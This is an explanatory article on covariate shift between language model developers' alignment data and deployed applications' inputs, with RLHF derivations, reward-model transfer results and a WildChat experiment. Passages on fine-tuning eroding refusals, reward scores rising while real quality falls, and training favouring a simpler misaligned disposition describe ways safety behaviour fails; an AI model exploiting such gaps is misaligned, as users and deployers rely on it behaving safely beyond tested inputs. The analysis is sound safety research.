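# Covariate shift between developers' alignment data and the inputs of deployed language model applications

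## What does it mean for the inputs to shift after a model has been aligned?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer first trains it on an enormous body of writing to teach it to write, then on a far smaller set of examples and judgments meant to make it behave acceptably, which includes refusing harmful requests, not making things up, and keeping to the actions its users have authorised. This later training is called alignment, and the prompts, model answers, ratings and practice tasks used in it are the alignment data. Other people, called deployers, then build applications on the finished model, such as a bank's help desk or a homework tutor. What the deployers' users type differs from what the developer collected or imagined for alignment.

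In statistics, covariate shift means that the inputs to a model change while the right answer to each input stays the same. Developers can correct a language model's behaviour only on the inputs they have, and nothing guarantees that the good behaviour extends to other inputs. How far it extends is mostly an empirical question, but it is hard to answer because building an application often also changes the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) and the standard by which people judge its answers. A drop in safety means something different depending on whether the inputs, the weights or the standard changed.

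### How a developer aligns a model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, a word or part of one. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more likely. OpenAI's public summary of what went into GPT-6 Astra puts the text at more than 10 trillion tokens. A model at this stage does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert (2025) prompts a pretrained model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues into executive orders, internet gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model built on that base, names him, adds his dates in office and stops.

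The first step is supervised fine-tuning. People, or now often other models, write good responses to a set of prompts, and the model trains on these responses with the same next-token prediction as before. Developers usually leave the prompt tokens out of the training loss, so the model learns to answer the prompts but not to predict them.

In the next stage, labellers rank several responses to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to score each response y to a prompt x as r(x, y). Training fits these scores to the rankings, usually by assuming that a labeller prefers response a to response b with probability σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores therefore give even odds, and the preference for the higher-scoring response becomes nearly certain as the gap widens.

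Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then puts the scores to use. The model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out this recipe for OpenAI's InstructGPT models. The main part of what they maximised is

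average over prompts x of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y for prompt x, π₀(y | x) is the probability under the supervised model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from that starting model. The average runs over the developer's own prompts. The demonstrations and rankings also cover only prompts that the developer collected or commissioned.

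Newer recipes add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a mathematical answer or runs a piece of code, so no reward model is needed. The overall outline remains the same. Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, as pretrained on large, diverse datasets and then post-trained towards the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution.

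### Where the prompts come from

Ouyang and colleagues had to decide at the outset which kinds of prompt the model should answer well. Most of their prompts came from people trying out earlier InstructGPT versions in OpenAI's Playground, a web page for experimenting with models. Labellers wrote the others, some to match uses customers had described when they applied for access. The datasets contained about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. More than 96% of the data was English. Of the customer prompts in the reward model's set, 45.6% asked the model to generate a piece of text and 3.5% asked it to classify something.

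OpenAI used no data from customers who were running the model in production to align InstructGPT. The alignment data consisted of prompts that people typed by hand while experimenting and prompts that labellers wrote based on their guesses about what applications would need.

Recent open models draw on a larger and more deliberately chosen mixture. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, lists about 2.25 million examples for the supervised stage of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. One mathematics collection supplies about 753,000 of them, often repeating a problem with different worked answers. WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot, supplies about 76,000. The three safety collections together supply about 86,000, a little under 4% of the total. The team also removed or thinned out WildChat topics it considered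 irrelevant, such as requests for images and bare greetings. It found that this improved the model's behavior, but the filtering also moved the data further from what people actually type.

Commercial developers publish less. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, a scorecard of the company's disclosures, quotes Anthropic as saying that it trained its Claude 4 models on public web text, data from labelling services and paid contractors, data from users who had opted in, and data it generated internally. The list covers training as a whole, so an outsider cannot tell from it which sources were used in the alignment stages, or in what proportions.

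Lambert advises that the best prompts resemble the model's downstream tasks. The developer of a general-purpose model can only partly follow this advice because deployers will invent many of those tasks later.

### Three ways to build an application

In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues used the name "foundation model" for a model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. They described such models as unfinished and warned that every adapted model inherits the defects of the foundation model it is built on. It is less clear whether the adapted model also inherits the good behaviour.

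Suppose a hotel chain wants to build a booking assistant from a general chat model. The cheapest way is prompt engineering. The chain writes a system prompt, a fixed text that the application puts before each guest's messages. The prompt might instruct the model to handle reservations for this chain, quote rates only from an attached list and turn down unrelated requests. The chain changes only the text the model receives, and the weights remain as the developer shipped them.

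Prompt tuning replaces the written instructions with learned ones. A language model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) placed a few extra vectors in front of the input and trained only those on examples of a task, keeping the model frozen. For a model with 11 billion parameters and a prompt of five vectors, they trained 20,480 numbers. The hotel chain would train its vectors on a few thousand past booking conversations and store them as a small file. The vectors need not correspond to any word in the model's vocabulary, so no developer could have typed them into its alignment data. Lester and colleagues found traces of the task's answer labels in their trained vectors but could otherwise make little sense of them.

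With fine-tuning, the chain continues training the model on those booking conversations and gets its own altered copy. The procedure is the same as in the developer's supervised stage, but the data is different. Past booking conversations probably contain few refusals of dangerous requests, and training on them changes the same weights that store the developer's alignment.

### The kinds of shift

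Let x be an input and y an acceptable response to it. Let P be the joint distribution of x and y in the developer's alignment data, and Q their joint distribution in the application. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, proposed dataset shift as the general term for any case where P(x, y) ≠ Q(x, y). Since P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x), and Q factors the same way, P and Q can differ in the distribution of inputs, in which responses are acceptable for a given input, or in both.

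Covariate shift is the case where P(x) ≠ Q(x) but P(y | x) = Q(y | x). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons, where a cat should still be labeled a cat. In the hotel, a guest might write, "My husband checked in this morning and I've lost my key, what's his room number?" The developer's data probably contains plenty of requests for other people's private details, but few in quite this form. The right response is still to withhold the number. Such a shift may do no harm. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in languages that were very rare in its fine-tuning data. But this isn't guaranteed, because a model can have a low average error under P(x) and still fail on inputs to which P(x) gives almost no weight.

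Label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, is the case where P(y) ≠ Q(y) but P(x | y) = Q(x | y). It suits problems in which the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. During a flu epidemic, more patients have flu, but the symptoms of flu stay the same. With a chat model, the request comes first and determines which responses are acceptable, so the definition fits only loosely. The nearest equivalent is a change in how often refusal is the right response. Suppose one developer prompt in twenty-five calls for a refusal, but only one hotel message in a thousand does. That would be label shift if the requests that should be refused looked alike in both places, but the message about the lost key suggests they don't.

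Concept drift occurs when P(y | x) ≠ Q(y | x), so the right response to the same input changes. For example, Ouyang and colleagues note that toxic text is harmful when a deployed chatbot produces it, but may be useful for training a toxicity detector. The standard also changed within their own project, where labellers put helpfulness to the user first when rating responses for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The best answer to a harmful request could therefore differ between training and evaluation.

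Moreno-Torres and colleagues prefer the name "concept shift". In problems where the input determines the label, they use it only when the relation between input and label changes while the distribution of inputs, P(x), stays the same. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) allows the inputs to change as well. Moreno-Torres and colleagues put cases where both change in a separate category, describing them as rarer and "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve". They were writing about classifiers. A new application of a language model may well involve both changes, though its deployer can at least write down the new standard.

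Researchers use these terms less consistently than the formulas suggest. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, uses "concept drift" narrowly, as another name for concept shift. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that researchers who work on data streams commonly use the term for any change, and *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) found that new terms had kept appearing since a 2012 paper by Moreno-Torres and colleagues tried to standardise them. "Covariate shift" has also been defined inconsistently. One definition collected in the 2012 paper, by Cieslak and Chawla, has P(y | x) changing, which is the reverse of the usual meaning. For language models the narrow senses are more useful, because unfamiliar inputs and new rules call for different remedies.

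Even in the narrow sense, P(y | x) is somewhat imprecise. The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a small change in the labelling standard could be hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreement between labellers.

### What changes in the booking assistant

| Route | Inputs | Model's weights | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt engineering | Change: guests' messages, with a system prompt in front | Same | Depends on the chain |
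| Prompt tuning | Change: guests' messages, with learned vectors in front | Same | Depends on the chain |
| Fine-tuning | Change: guests' messages | Change | Depends on the chain |

The last column is the same for every route because the standard depends on what the chain wants. If the chain is happy for the assistant to help with anything a general chat model would, the developer's standard still applies. But if it wants the assistant to turn down a guest who asks for a Python script, the right response to an ordinary request has changed.

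Whether that counts as concept drift depends on what x includes. Under prompt engineering, the model receives the system prompt together with the guest's message. If x includes both, the developer's standard may already cover the case, since developers generally train models to respect a deployer's reasonable restrictions. In that case only the inputs have shifted, and the model applies a familiar rule to an unfamiliar system prompt. If x is the guest's message alone, the standard has changed. The wider definition seems better, since the model's output depends on everything in its context. After fine-tuning, though, the chain may drop the system prompt altogether. The original model and the booking assistant then receive the same input but should respond differently, which is concept drift under either definition.

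Fine-tuning raises a further difficulty because it changes the model's weights, while covariate shift strictly means a change in the inputs alone. Suppose the chain gives the model the same harmful request before and after fine-tuning, and the model refuses the first time but complies the second. The loss of safety then comes from the changed weights. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) compares models before and after training in this way, and finds that supervised fine-tuning changes their scores on alignment tests considerably more than reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does.

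In deployed applications, the two causes occur together. When a fine-tuned booking assistant gives out the husband's room number, the cause may be the unfamiliar form of the request, the altered weights, or an interaction between them. The hotel chain would have to run both the original and the fine-tuned model on the developer's test prompts and on its own guests' messages, then compare all four results, to separate these effects.

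## Why does good behaviour on the developer's inputs not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere?

A developer's safety test gives an average score over the developer's inputs. An application has different inputs, and often a different model and a different standard for good behaviour. Changing these one at a time helps show how much each contributes to the difference in score.

Let f(x, y; s) be 1 if response y to input x is unacceptable under standard s, and 0 if it is acceptable. A model's risk is its expected failure rate:

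R(P, θ, s) = average of f(x, y; s), over inputs x drawn from P(x) and responses y from the model with weights θ

The developer measures R(P, θ₀, s₀) and the application ends up with R(Q, θ₁, s₁). The difference between them is the sum of three terms:

Inputs: R(Q, θ₀, s₀) − R(P, θ₀, s₀)

Weights: R(Q, θ₁, s₀) − R(Q, θ₀, s₀)

Standard: R(Q, θ₁, s₁) − R(Q, θ₁, s₀)

This always holds because the intermediate quantities cancel when the lines are added. Suppose the hotel chain's original model fails on 0.3% of the developer's prompts and 1.0% of guests' messages. After fine-tuning, it fails on 2.5% of guests' messages by the developer's standard and 4.0% by the chain's own stricter rules. Of the rise from 0.3% to 4.0%, the change in inputs accounts for 0.7 percentage points, the change in weights for 1.5 and the change in standard for 1.5.

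The split depends somewhat on the order of the changes. If the fine-tuned model fails on only 0.5% of the developer's prompts, then changing the weights before the inputs attributes 0.2 points to the weights and 2.0 to the inputs. The 1.3 points that move from one term to the other are an interaction, which arises because fine-tuning increased failures mostly on inputs the developer never tested. Under pure covariate shift, only the inputs term remains, and it can be large by itself.

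### How a rare failure becomes a common one

Take a model that fails on 0.1% of chat inputs and 10% of inputs that involve using tools. The developer's test set is 98% chat and 2% tool use, so the measured failure rate is

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 10% = 0.298%

A deployer builds an agent whose inputs are 10% chat and 90% tool use:

0.10 × 0.1% + 0.90 × 10% = 9.01%

The failure rate is thirty times higher, even though the model, the standard, and the model's behaviour on each kind of input are unchanged.

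A developer who knew the application's mix could have predicted this from the original test results. The average of any quantity g(x) under Q equals the average of g(x) × Q(x)/P(x) under P, provided P(x) is positive wherever Q(x) is. The ratio Q(x)/P(x) is called the importance weight. Here, each chat result has a weight of 0.10/0.98 ≈ 0.102, and each tool-use result has a weight of 0.90/0.02 = 45.

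Weighting the developer's samples makes the estimate less precise. A common measure of how many direct samples would give the same precision is n divided by the average squared importance weight. That average is 0.98 × 0.102² + 0.02 × 45² ≈ 40.5, so 10,000 of the developer's samples are equivalent to about 247 from the application. Only 200 of the 10,000 tests involve tools, but they carry 90% of the total weight. The developer would expect about 20 tool-use failures, give or take roughly four, and each one moves the estimate by about 0.45 percentage points. The estimate of 9.01% therefore has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for 10,000 inputs drawn from the application itself.

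Reweighting is harder in practice than in this two-category example. Real prompts aren't labelled by category, nobody knows Q(x)/P(x) for a whole prompt, and the tool-use inputs in the developer's test may differ from those in the application. If the test contained no tool use, reweighting could not recover the failure rate on tool-use inputs.

### What ideal preference training would produce

So far P has only affected measurement. It may also affect what the model learns, but this is less obvious because it doesn't in the ideal version of preference training.

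For a single input x, the RLHF objective is the sum over responses y of

π(y | x) [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ]

where the supervised model π₀ serves as the reference policy. Define a new policy by

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(x, y) = β log( π\*(y | x)/π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x). Putting this into the objective turns it into

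β log Z(x) − β × KL( π ‖ π\* )

The KL divergence is the average under π of log( π(y | x)/π\*(y | x) ). It is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π\* is the unique optimum. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising model outputs, derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and credits it to Rafailov and colleagues. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes the result as tilting the reference policy towards high-reward responses.

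The full objective is the sum of these single-input objectives, each multiplied by P(x). If the model's responses to each input can be set independently, each term can be maximised separately, and multiplying a term by a positive number doesn't change which responses maximise it. The best policy on inputs where P(x) is positive therefore doesn't depend on how large P(x) is, so training with 2% tool use would lead to the same policy as training with 90%.

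Even this ideal policy can behave badly on particular inputs, because its behaviour on each input depends on π₀ and r for that input. Suppose the reference policy refuses a certain harmful request 1% of the time, and the reward for refusing is 1 higher than for complying. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of refusal by e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the model refuses 99.6% of the time. With β = 0.5, the multiplier is only e², and the model refuses about 7% of the time. If the reward model wrongly scores refusal 0.2 below compliance for this request, the refusal rate at β = 0.1 falls from 1% to about 0.14%.

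### How the developer's distribution comes back in

Where P(x) = 0, the objective contains no term for x. The model's behaviour on x then depends on how training on other inputs generalises, and the model may revert to continuing text as it learned to do in pretraining.

Where P(x) is positive but small, the developer has few examples. Among InstructGPT's roughly 31,000 reinforcement learning prompts, a kind of request that makes up one in ten thousand would have appeared about three times. The formula for π\* does not account for this scarcity because it assumes exact averages. It also does not guarantee that training reaches the optimum in a reasonable time. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a case with a single prompt and exact gradients, so there is no sampling noise. The base model is twice as likely to give a second-best response as the best one. As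 training moves probability away from the worthless responses, this gap widens. Expected reward rises throughout this phase, but the policy's coverage, roughly its chance of producing the best response, becomes exponentially worse before training can settle near the optimum.

Training also can't set a language model's response to each input independently, because the same weights produce all the responses. For example, a model might have a single caution setting c, between 0 and 1, whose best value is 0 for chat and 1 for tool use. Its loss on each input is the squared distance between c and the best value. Training on the 98/2 mix gives c = 0.02. In the 10/90 application, this setting has an average loss of 0.86, while the best single setting for that mix, c = 0.9, would have a loss of 0.09. With a separate setting for each kind of input, training on either mix would bring the loss to zero,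 and P would again not matter. It is hard to say how much a real model resembles the one-setting case.

The reward function brings P in as well, since the developer learns it from labelled prompts. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) assumes good coverage by the policy that collects the data precisely so that the learned reward will generalise to unseen prompts and responses. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the damage when coverage is imperfect. For rewards between 0 and 1, they show that

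average reward error in the application ≤ C × (root-mean-square reward error on the labelled data)

where C is at most the product of a coefficient for the change in prompts and one for the change in responses. The prompt coefficient is the square root of the average squared importance weight, the same quantity that determined the effective sample size. In the tool-use example it is √40.5, or about 6.4. A reward model with a typical error of 0.05 on the labelled data could then be off by as much as 0.32 on average in the application, even if the responses had not shifted at all.

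That worst case requires nearly all of the reward model's error to fall on tool-use prompts, but a developer who looks only at the overall error could not rule it out. The coefficient for responses grows as the trained policy moves away from the one that produced the labelled responses, so optimising harder against the reward model weakens the guarantee.

### When covariate shift should do little harm

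Classical statistics gives a more encouraging result for well-specified models, meaning those that can reproduce the true relation between inputs and outputs exactly under some setting of their parameters. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) showed that, with ample data, ordinary maximum likelihood is the best choice for such models even when the inputs shift. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the observed outputs most probable. If the model is misspecified, weighting each example by Q(x)/P(x) is best in the limit of large samples. For moderate samples, the best weights lie between equal weights and this ratio.

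*Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) gives a short proof that the true parameters minimise expected log loss under both P and Q. For any input x, their expected log loss is at least as low as that of any other parameters, and the gap is a KL divergence. Because this holds at every input, it also holds on average under either distribution. P dropped out of ideal preference training for a similar reason.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024) extended the result to finite samples in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation Is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. With n examples, the excess error in the application is on the order of Tr(I_Q I_P⁻¹)/n. I_P is the Fisher information matrix for the developer's data, which measures how precisely the data determine each parameter, and I_Q is the corresponding matrix for the application. They proved that no algorithm can improve on this error by more than a constant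 factor.

A shift that does no harm with unlimited data can therefore still increase the number of examples the developer needs. For a simple regression with one parameter for chat and another for tool use, the trace is 0.102 + 45 ≈ 45.1, compared with 2 without the shift. The developer therefore needs about 23 times as many examples to reach the same accuracy in the application.

Supervised fine-tuning and reward-model training both use maximum likelihood, so the theorem is relevant to them, though not directly to the reinforcement learning that follows. The theorem requires the model to be well-specified, meaning that it can represent the true relationship between inputs and outputs. Ge and colleagues argue that large models are expressive enough to meet this condition "approximately". *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida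 and Sugiyama, 2025) instead assumes that reward models generally cannot represent the true human reward function. Neither paper measures how close a commercial model comes to being well-specified.

The condition that the training loss has a single minimum looks harder to satisfy. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) emphasises that many different settings of a neural network's weights can fit the training data equally well and still behave differently outside it. A more expressive network is more likely to be well specified, but it also allows more of these settings. Greater expressiveness also makes importance weighting less useful. Ge and colleagues cite work on overparametrised linear models in which reweighting gave the same result as no reweighting once training error reached zero. The condition of ample data fails almost by definition for applications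 the developer didn't anticipate.

The theorem also requires the right answer to each input to stay the same. Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, studied linear regression in which the relation between input and output changes at test time. If the change was large enough, more training data made predictions worse.

### How well do reward models transfer?

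Researchers can directly test how far a learned standard generalises by training a reward model on one set of human preferences and scoring it on another. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* with three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They mainly studied strong models that learn from a weaker model's labels, but for comparison they also trained 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models on each dataset's original labels.

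A Llama reward model trained on HelpSteer3, a helpfulness dataset, picked the preferred response in 79.3% of held-out HelpSteer3 pairs but only 61.0% of pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, where guessing would get 50%. Part of this drop occurred because Anthropic's test is harder, since even a model trained on Anthropic's own data scored only 72.6% on it. Training on a different dataset therefore accounts for about 12 points of the 18-point drop. Averaged over all pairs of datasets and both model families, the loss from this mismatch was 5.2 points. Training on a weaker model's labels in the simplest way lowered accuracy by only about another 1.2 points, which suggests that the mismatch between datasets was the bigger problem.

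These results don't isolate the effect of covariate shift. HelpSteer3 prompts average 565 tokens and Anthropic's average 162, but the datasets also differ in where the responses came from and how people or models judged them. Le and colleagues therefore measured the combined effect of differences in inputs and in standard.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) varies the preferences used to judge responses more than it varies the inputs. Most benchmarks assume one universal preference. On *RMGAP*'s 1,097 test cases, the best of 24 reward models chose correctly 49.27% of the time. So a reward model can do well on common benchmarks and still be a poor guide to what a particular deployer wants.

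*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a method that steers a model's output towards high reward as it generates text. After training on Reddit-style prompts, the method still beat the alternatives on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. But a reward model scored the answers, and all the methods, including this one, could have got worse after the shift.

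A reward model's inputs include the response as well as the prompt, so they can undergo covariate shift even when the prompts don't change. As reinforcement learning changes the policy, the reward model has to score responses unlike those it was trained on. Its scores keep rising while the quality people would perceive stalls or declines. Ackermann and colleagues treated this as covariate shift in a misspecified model and retrained the reward model with importance weights as the policy changed. On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of summaries that beat the reference from 62.9% under standard training to 73.6%, as judged by a larger reward model rather than by people.

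The importance weights account for only part of this gain. The ratios between whole responses varied so much that Ackermann and colleagues had to flatten them by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into about 1.014. In a single-run comparison, standard training had a win rate of 59.6% and their full method 71.7%. A version that kept the old reward model and only updated the reference policy in the KL penalty reached 67.5%.

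### Do capabilities generalise further than alignment?

Some alignment researchers expect safety behaviour to be more fragile under shift than competence, because models get less correction on which requests to refuse than on subjects like arithmetic, grammar and the behaviour of a computer. Those subjects are the same in every application, pretraining covers them in enormous variety, and a model that gets them wrong tends to fail visibly. Refusals have no comparable source of correction. A model learns which requests to refuse mainly from alignment data, which covers far fewer situations.

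Several dispositions can fit the same alignment data. A model might refuse requests because they are harmful, or because their wording resembles that of requests it learned to refuse. Both dispositions lead to the same behaviour on the developer's inputs, but to different behaviour on some other inputs. The model may still be able to carry out the requests in those cases.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add a reason why training might favour the worse disposition. In Bayesian learning with n examples, the preferred solution is approximately the one with the lowest value of

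n × (average loss) + λ log n

where λ measures the solution's complexity. A simple, misaligned solution can therefore beat a complex, aligned one that fits better, until n is large enough. Suppose the aligned solution has a λ that is 10 higher, and its loss is 0.05 lower on tool use and no different on chat. With 2% tool use, it wins only after about 117,000 examples. With 90%, it needs about 1,650. The numbers are invented, but they show how the developer's mix could decide which disposition a model acquires. The theory describes Bayesian inference, and ordinary training may not follow it closely.

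The argument's weak point is that this mathematics is not specific to alignment. Training can also favour a simple but wrong solution for a capability, so the asymmetry between capabilities and alignment depends on the claim that capabilities receive broader and more reliable correction. That seems plausible for coding, where tests catch mistakes, but less plausible for tasks such as giving tactful advice.

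The available evidence doesn't show a general asymmetry. In Le and colleagues' results, models trained on original labels lost an average of 8.4 points on helpfulness when moved between datasets, but only 2.0 on harmlessness, the reverse of what a simple version of the argument predicts. The harmlessness results varied widely, though. Models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF lost between 7.7 and 10.5 points on the other two datasets, while models trained on those two did better on PKU-SafeRLHF than models trained on it. Ordinary instruction following can also be fragile. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) reports that models trained on prompts from other user groups or regions lost nearly nine in ten comparisons with models trained on matching prompts.

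None of these comparisons fully settles the matter. Judging which of two answers is less harmful is a different skill from refusing a harmful request, and judging helpfulness is only loosely a capability. A better test applies the same change of inputs to one model and scores both its safety and its usefulness, as experiments with rewritten prompts do. Even then, the scores need careful interpretation, because people tolerate fewer safety failures than ordinary mistakes. A coding assistant that gets one more task in a hundred wrong is slightly worse, but one that carries out one more harmful request in a hundred may be unfit to release. Safety could therefore look more fragile than usefulness even if both degraded at the same rate.

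## How different are real users' inputs from the data models are trained on?

Commercial developers publish little about their alignment prompts, and deployers rarely publish their users' messages, so most of the evidence on how the two differ comes from a few open projects and one large public collection of chat logs.

### What developers have disclosed

In the InstructGPT paper of 2022, Ouyang and colleagues found that 45.6% of customer prompts asked for a piece of text, 12.4% were open questions, 11.2% were brainstorming and 8.4% were chat. About 19% were requests that normally come with a text to work on, such as rewriting, summarising, classifying or answering from a passage. The team kept at most 200 prompts per user and removed prompts that shared a long opening with another, which stopped a few customers from dominating the data. But applications typically put the same instructions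 at the start of every request, so the second step would also have removed much of what they send.

The paper also gives an early estimate of how much mismatched prompts reduce performance. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks rewritten as instructions. On customers' prompts, the FLAN model won only 30% of comparisons with a model fine-tuned on OpenAI's own demonstrations, and the T0 model won 27%. Some of that gap probably comes from the answers rather than the prompts, since OpenAI's labellers wrote their answers for this purpose.

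Among recent models, *Olmo 3* has an unusually complete account. These are the figures for Olmo 3 Instruct, the family's model for everyday chat:

| Training stage | Prompts | From WildChat | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2,152,112 | 14% | 11% | 5% |
| Preference tuning | 259,922 | 12% | none | 10% |
| Reinforcement learning | 171,950 | 11% | none | none |

Real users' conversations are a minority at every training stage. Tool use appears only in the supervised stage, so no preference label or reward in this data concerns how the model uses tools. Anthropic's alignment mix for Claude 4 was also chat-only. The Olmo team limited WildChat to 35% of the preference prompts, and a footnote suggests that reading the prompts led them to do so. In an intermediate set of 57,819 general chat prompts for reinforcement learning, the character names Natsuki, Monika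 and Sayori each appeared more than a thousand times, mostly a sign of role-play. The team limited every character to at most ten appearances. This is reasonable for a general assistant, but a role-play application will mostly receive the kind of input that the team removed.

The safety prompts are also short. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) breaks down a version of the same preference data by length and puts the average safety prompt at about 54 tokens. The category it labels "long-context" averages only 774 tokens, or a little over a page of text.

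There is no standard distribution of alignment data, so an application that is unfamiliar to one model may be familiar to another. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports that the supervised mixture for Tucano 2, a family of Portuguese models, is 80.1% general instructions, 2.0% function calling and 0.3% answering from retrieved documents by token count. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares open preference datasets and finds that mathematics makes up 28.9% of the one called ORPO and 3.3% of HelpSteer.

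The European Union now requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, a dataset compiled from these summaries, lists their contents as a size band for each type of data, a cut-off date, and yes-or-no answers about the kinds of source used. Answers like these can show that a provider trained on user data, but not how its alignment prompts divide between chat and tool use.

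### An experiment with real users' prompts

Researchers can use chat logs to measure how much inputs vary between groups of real users. Seegmiller and Preum did this in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, with a method they call LENS. They used WildChat, a collection of conversations that people shared in return for free access to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They took the version without toxic conversations and kept the first prompt and answer from each English conversation, about 479,000 pairs.

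They divided these pairs in three ways. For time, they sorted the pairs by date into twelve equal parts, which they call months. For user groups, they grouped people by how early they first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day, which gave eight usable groups. For place, they chose nine cities and regions, including California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. Pairing a training set from one part with test prompts from another produced 192 settings.

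In each setting, GPT-4o judged which of two fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained model answered 100 test prompts better. One copy was fine-tuned on the mismatched prompts and the other, the oracle, on prompts from the target group, excluding the test prompts. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on each of 27 mismatched training sets, producing 81 models in addition to the oracles.

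They measured the shift itself mainly with MAUVE, a score originally designed to compare machine-written text with human text. The method converts each prompt into a vector, so that similar prompts lie close together, and groups the vectors into clusters. Let p and q be the shares of each set of prompts that fall into each cluster. The KL divergence between p and q would be infinite if one set had prompts in a cluster that the other lacked, so MAUVE compares each of them with a mixture

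r = λp + (1 − λ)q

As λ goes from 0 to 1, the two divergences trace a curve, and the score is the area under a rescaled version of it. A score near 1 means the two sets are spread over the clusters in nearly the same proportions, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. A score of 0.05 doesn't mean that 5% of the prompts match.

| Split | Settings | Average MAUVE | Mismatched model lost | Won | Tied |
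|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Random samples | 72 | 0.96 | – | – | – |

In all three splits, the training and test sets differ far more than random samples of WildChat do. In the split by time, both the shift and the losses grew as the gap between training and test months widened. Seegmiller and Preum read 90 contrasting pairs of prompts and found that later prompts tended to be longer and to specify a format, and that heavy users often sent the same template repeatedly.

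### What the loss rates mean

User groups differ less than time periods by MAUVE, yet the loss rate across user groups is twice as high. Much of this could come from the experiment's design, because the oracle for time shares training data with the model it is compared against. For month 7, the oracle's training prompts came from months 0 to 7, so only about an eighth were from the target month, and a model trained on months 0 to 3 used prompts from half of those months. For user groups and places, all of the oracle's training prompts came from the target group or place. A model trained on Tokyo's prompts and tested on California's had a MAUVE score of 0.54, the same as the average for time, but it lost 77% of its comparisons.

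User groups and places make a fairer comparison, since their oracles were built in the same way. Their MAUVE scores differ by a factor of twelve, but their loss rates differ by one percentage point. Both loss rates are so high that they have little room to rise, which may hide some effect of the larger shift. Still, a deployer who took the user groups' MAUVE score of 0.6 as a sign that the model would perform well on them would have been badly wrong.

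Surprisingly, the mismatched models almost never won. Repeated templates seem a more likely cause than differences in answer quality. WildChat's answers come from several OpenAI models, so some groups may have had better ones. But the study tested every pair of groups and places in both directions, so a model trained on better answers should have won in one direction and lost in the other, whereas the mismatched side lost in both. If one person sent hundreds of variants of a prompt, some could have ended up in the oracle's training data and others in the test, even with exact duplicates removed. Ouyang and colleagues had avoided this by putting each user's prompts entirely in either training or testing. A deployer with regular customers would get the same benefit from training on their templates, but that would be weak evidence of how well instruction following generalises to new users.

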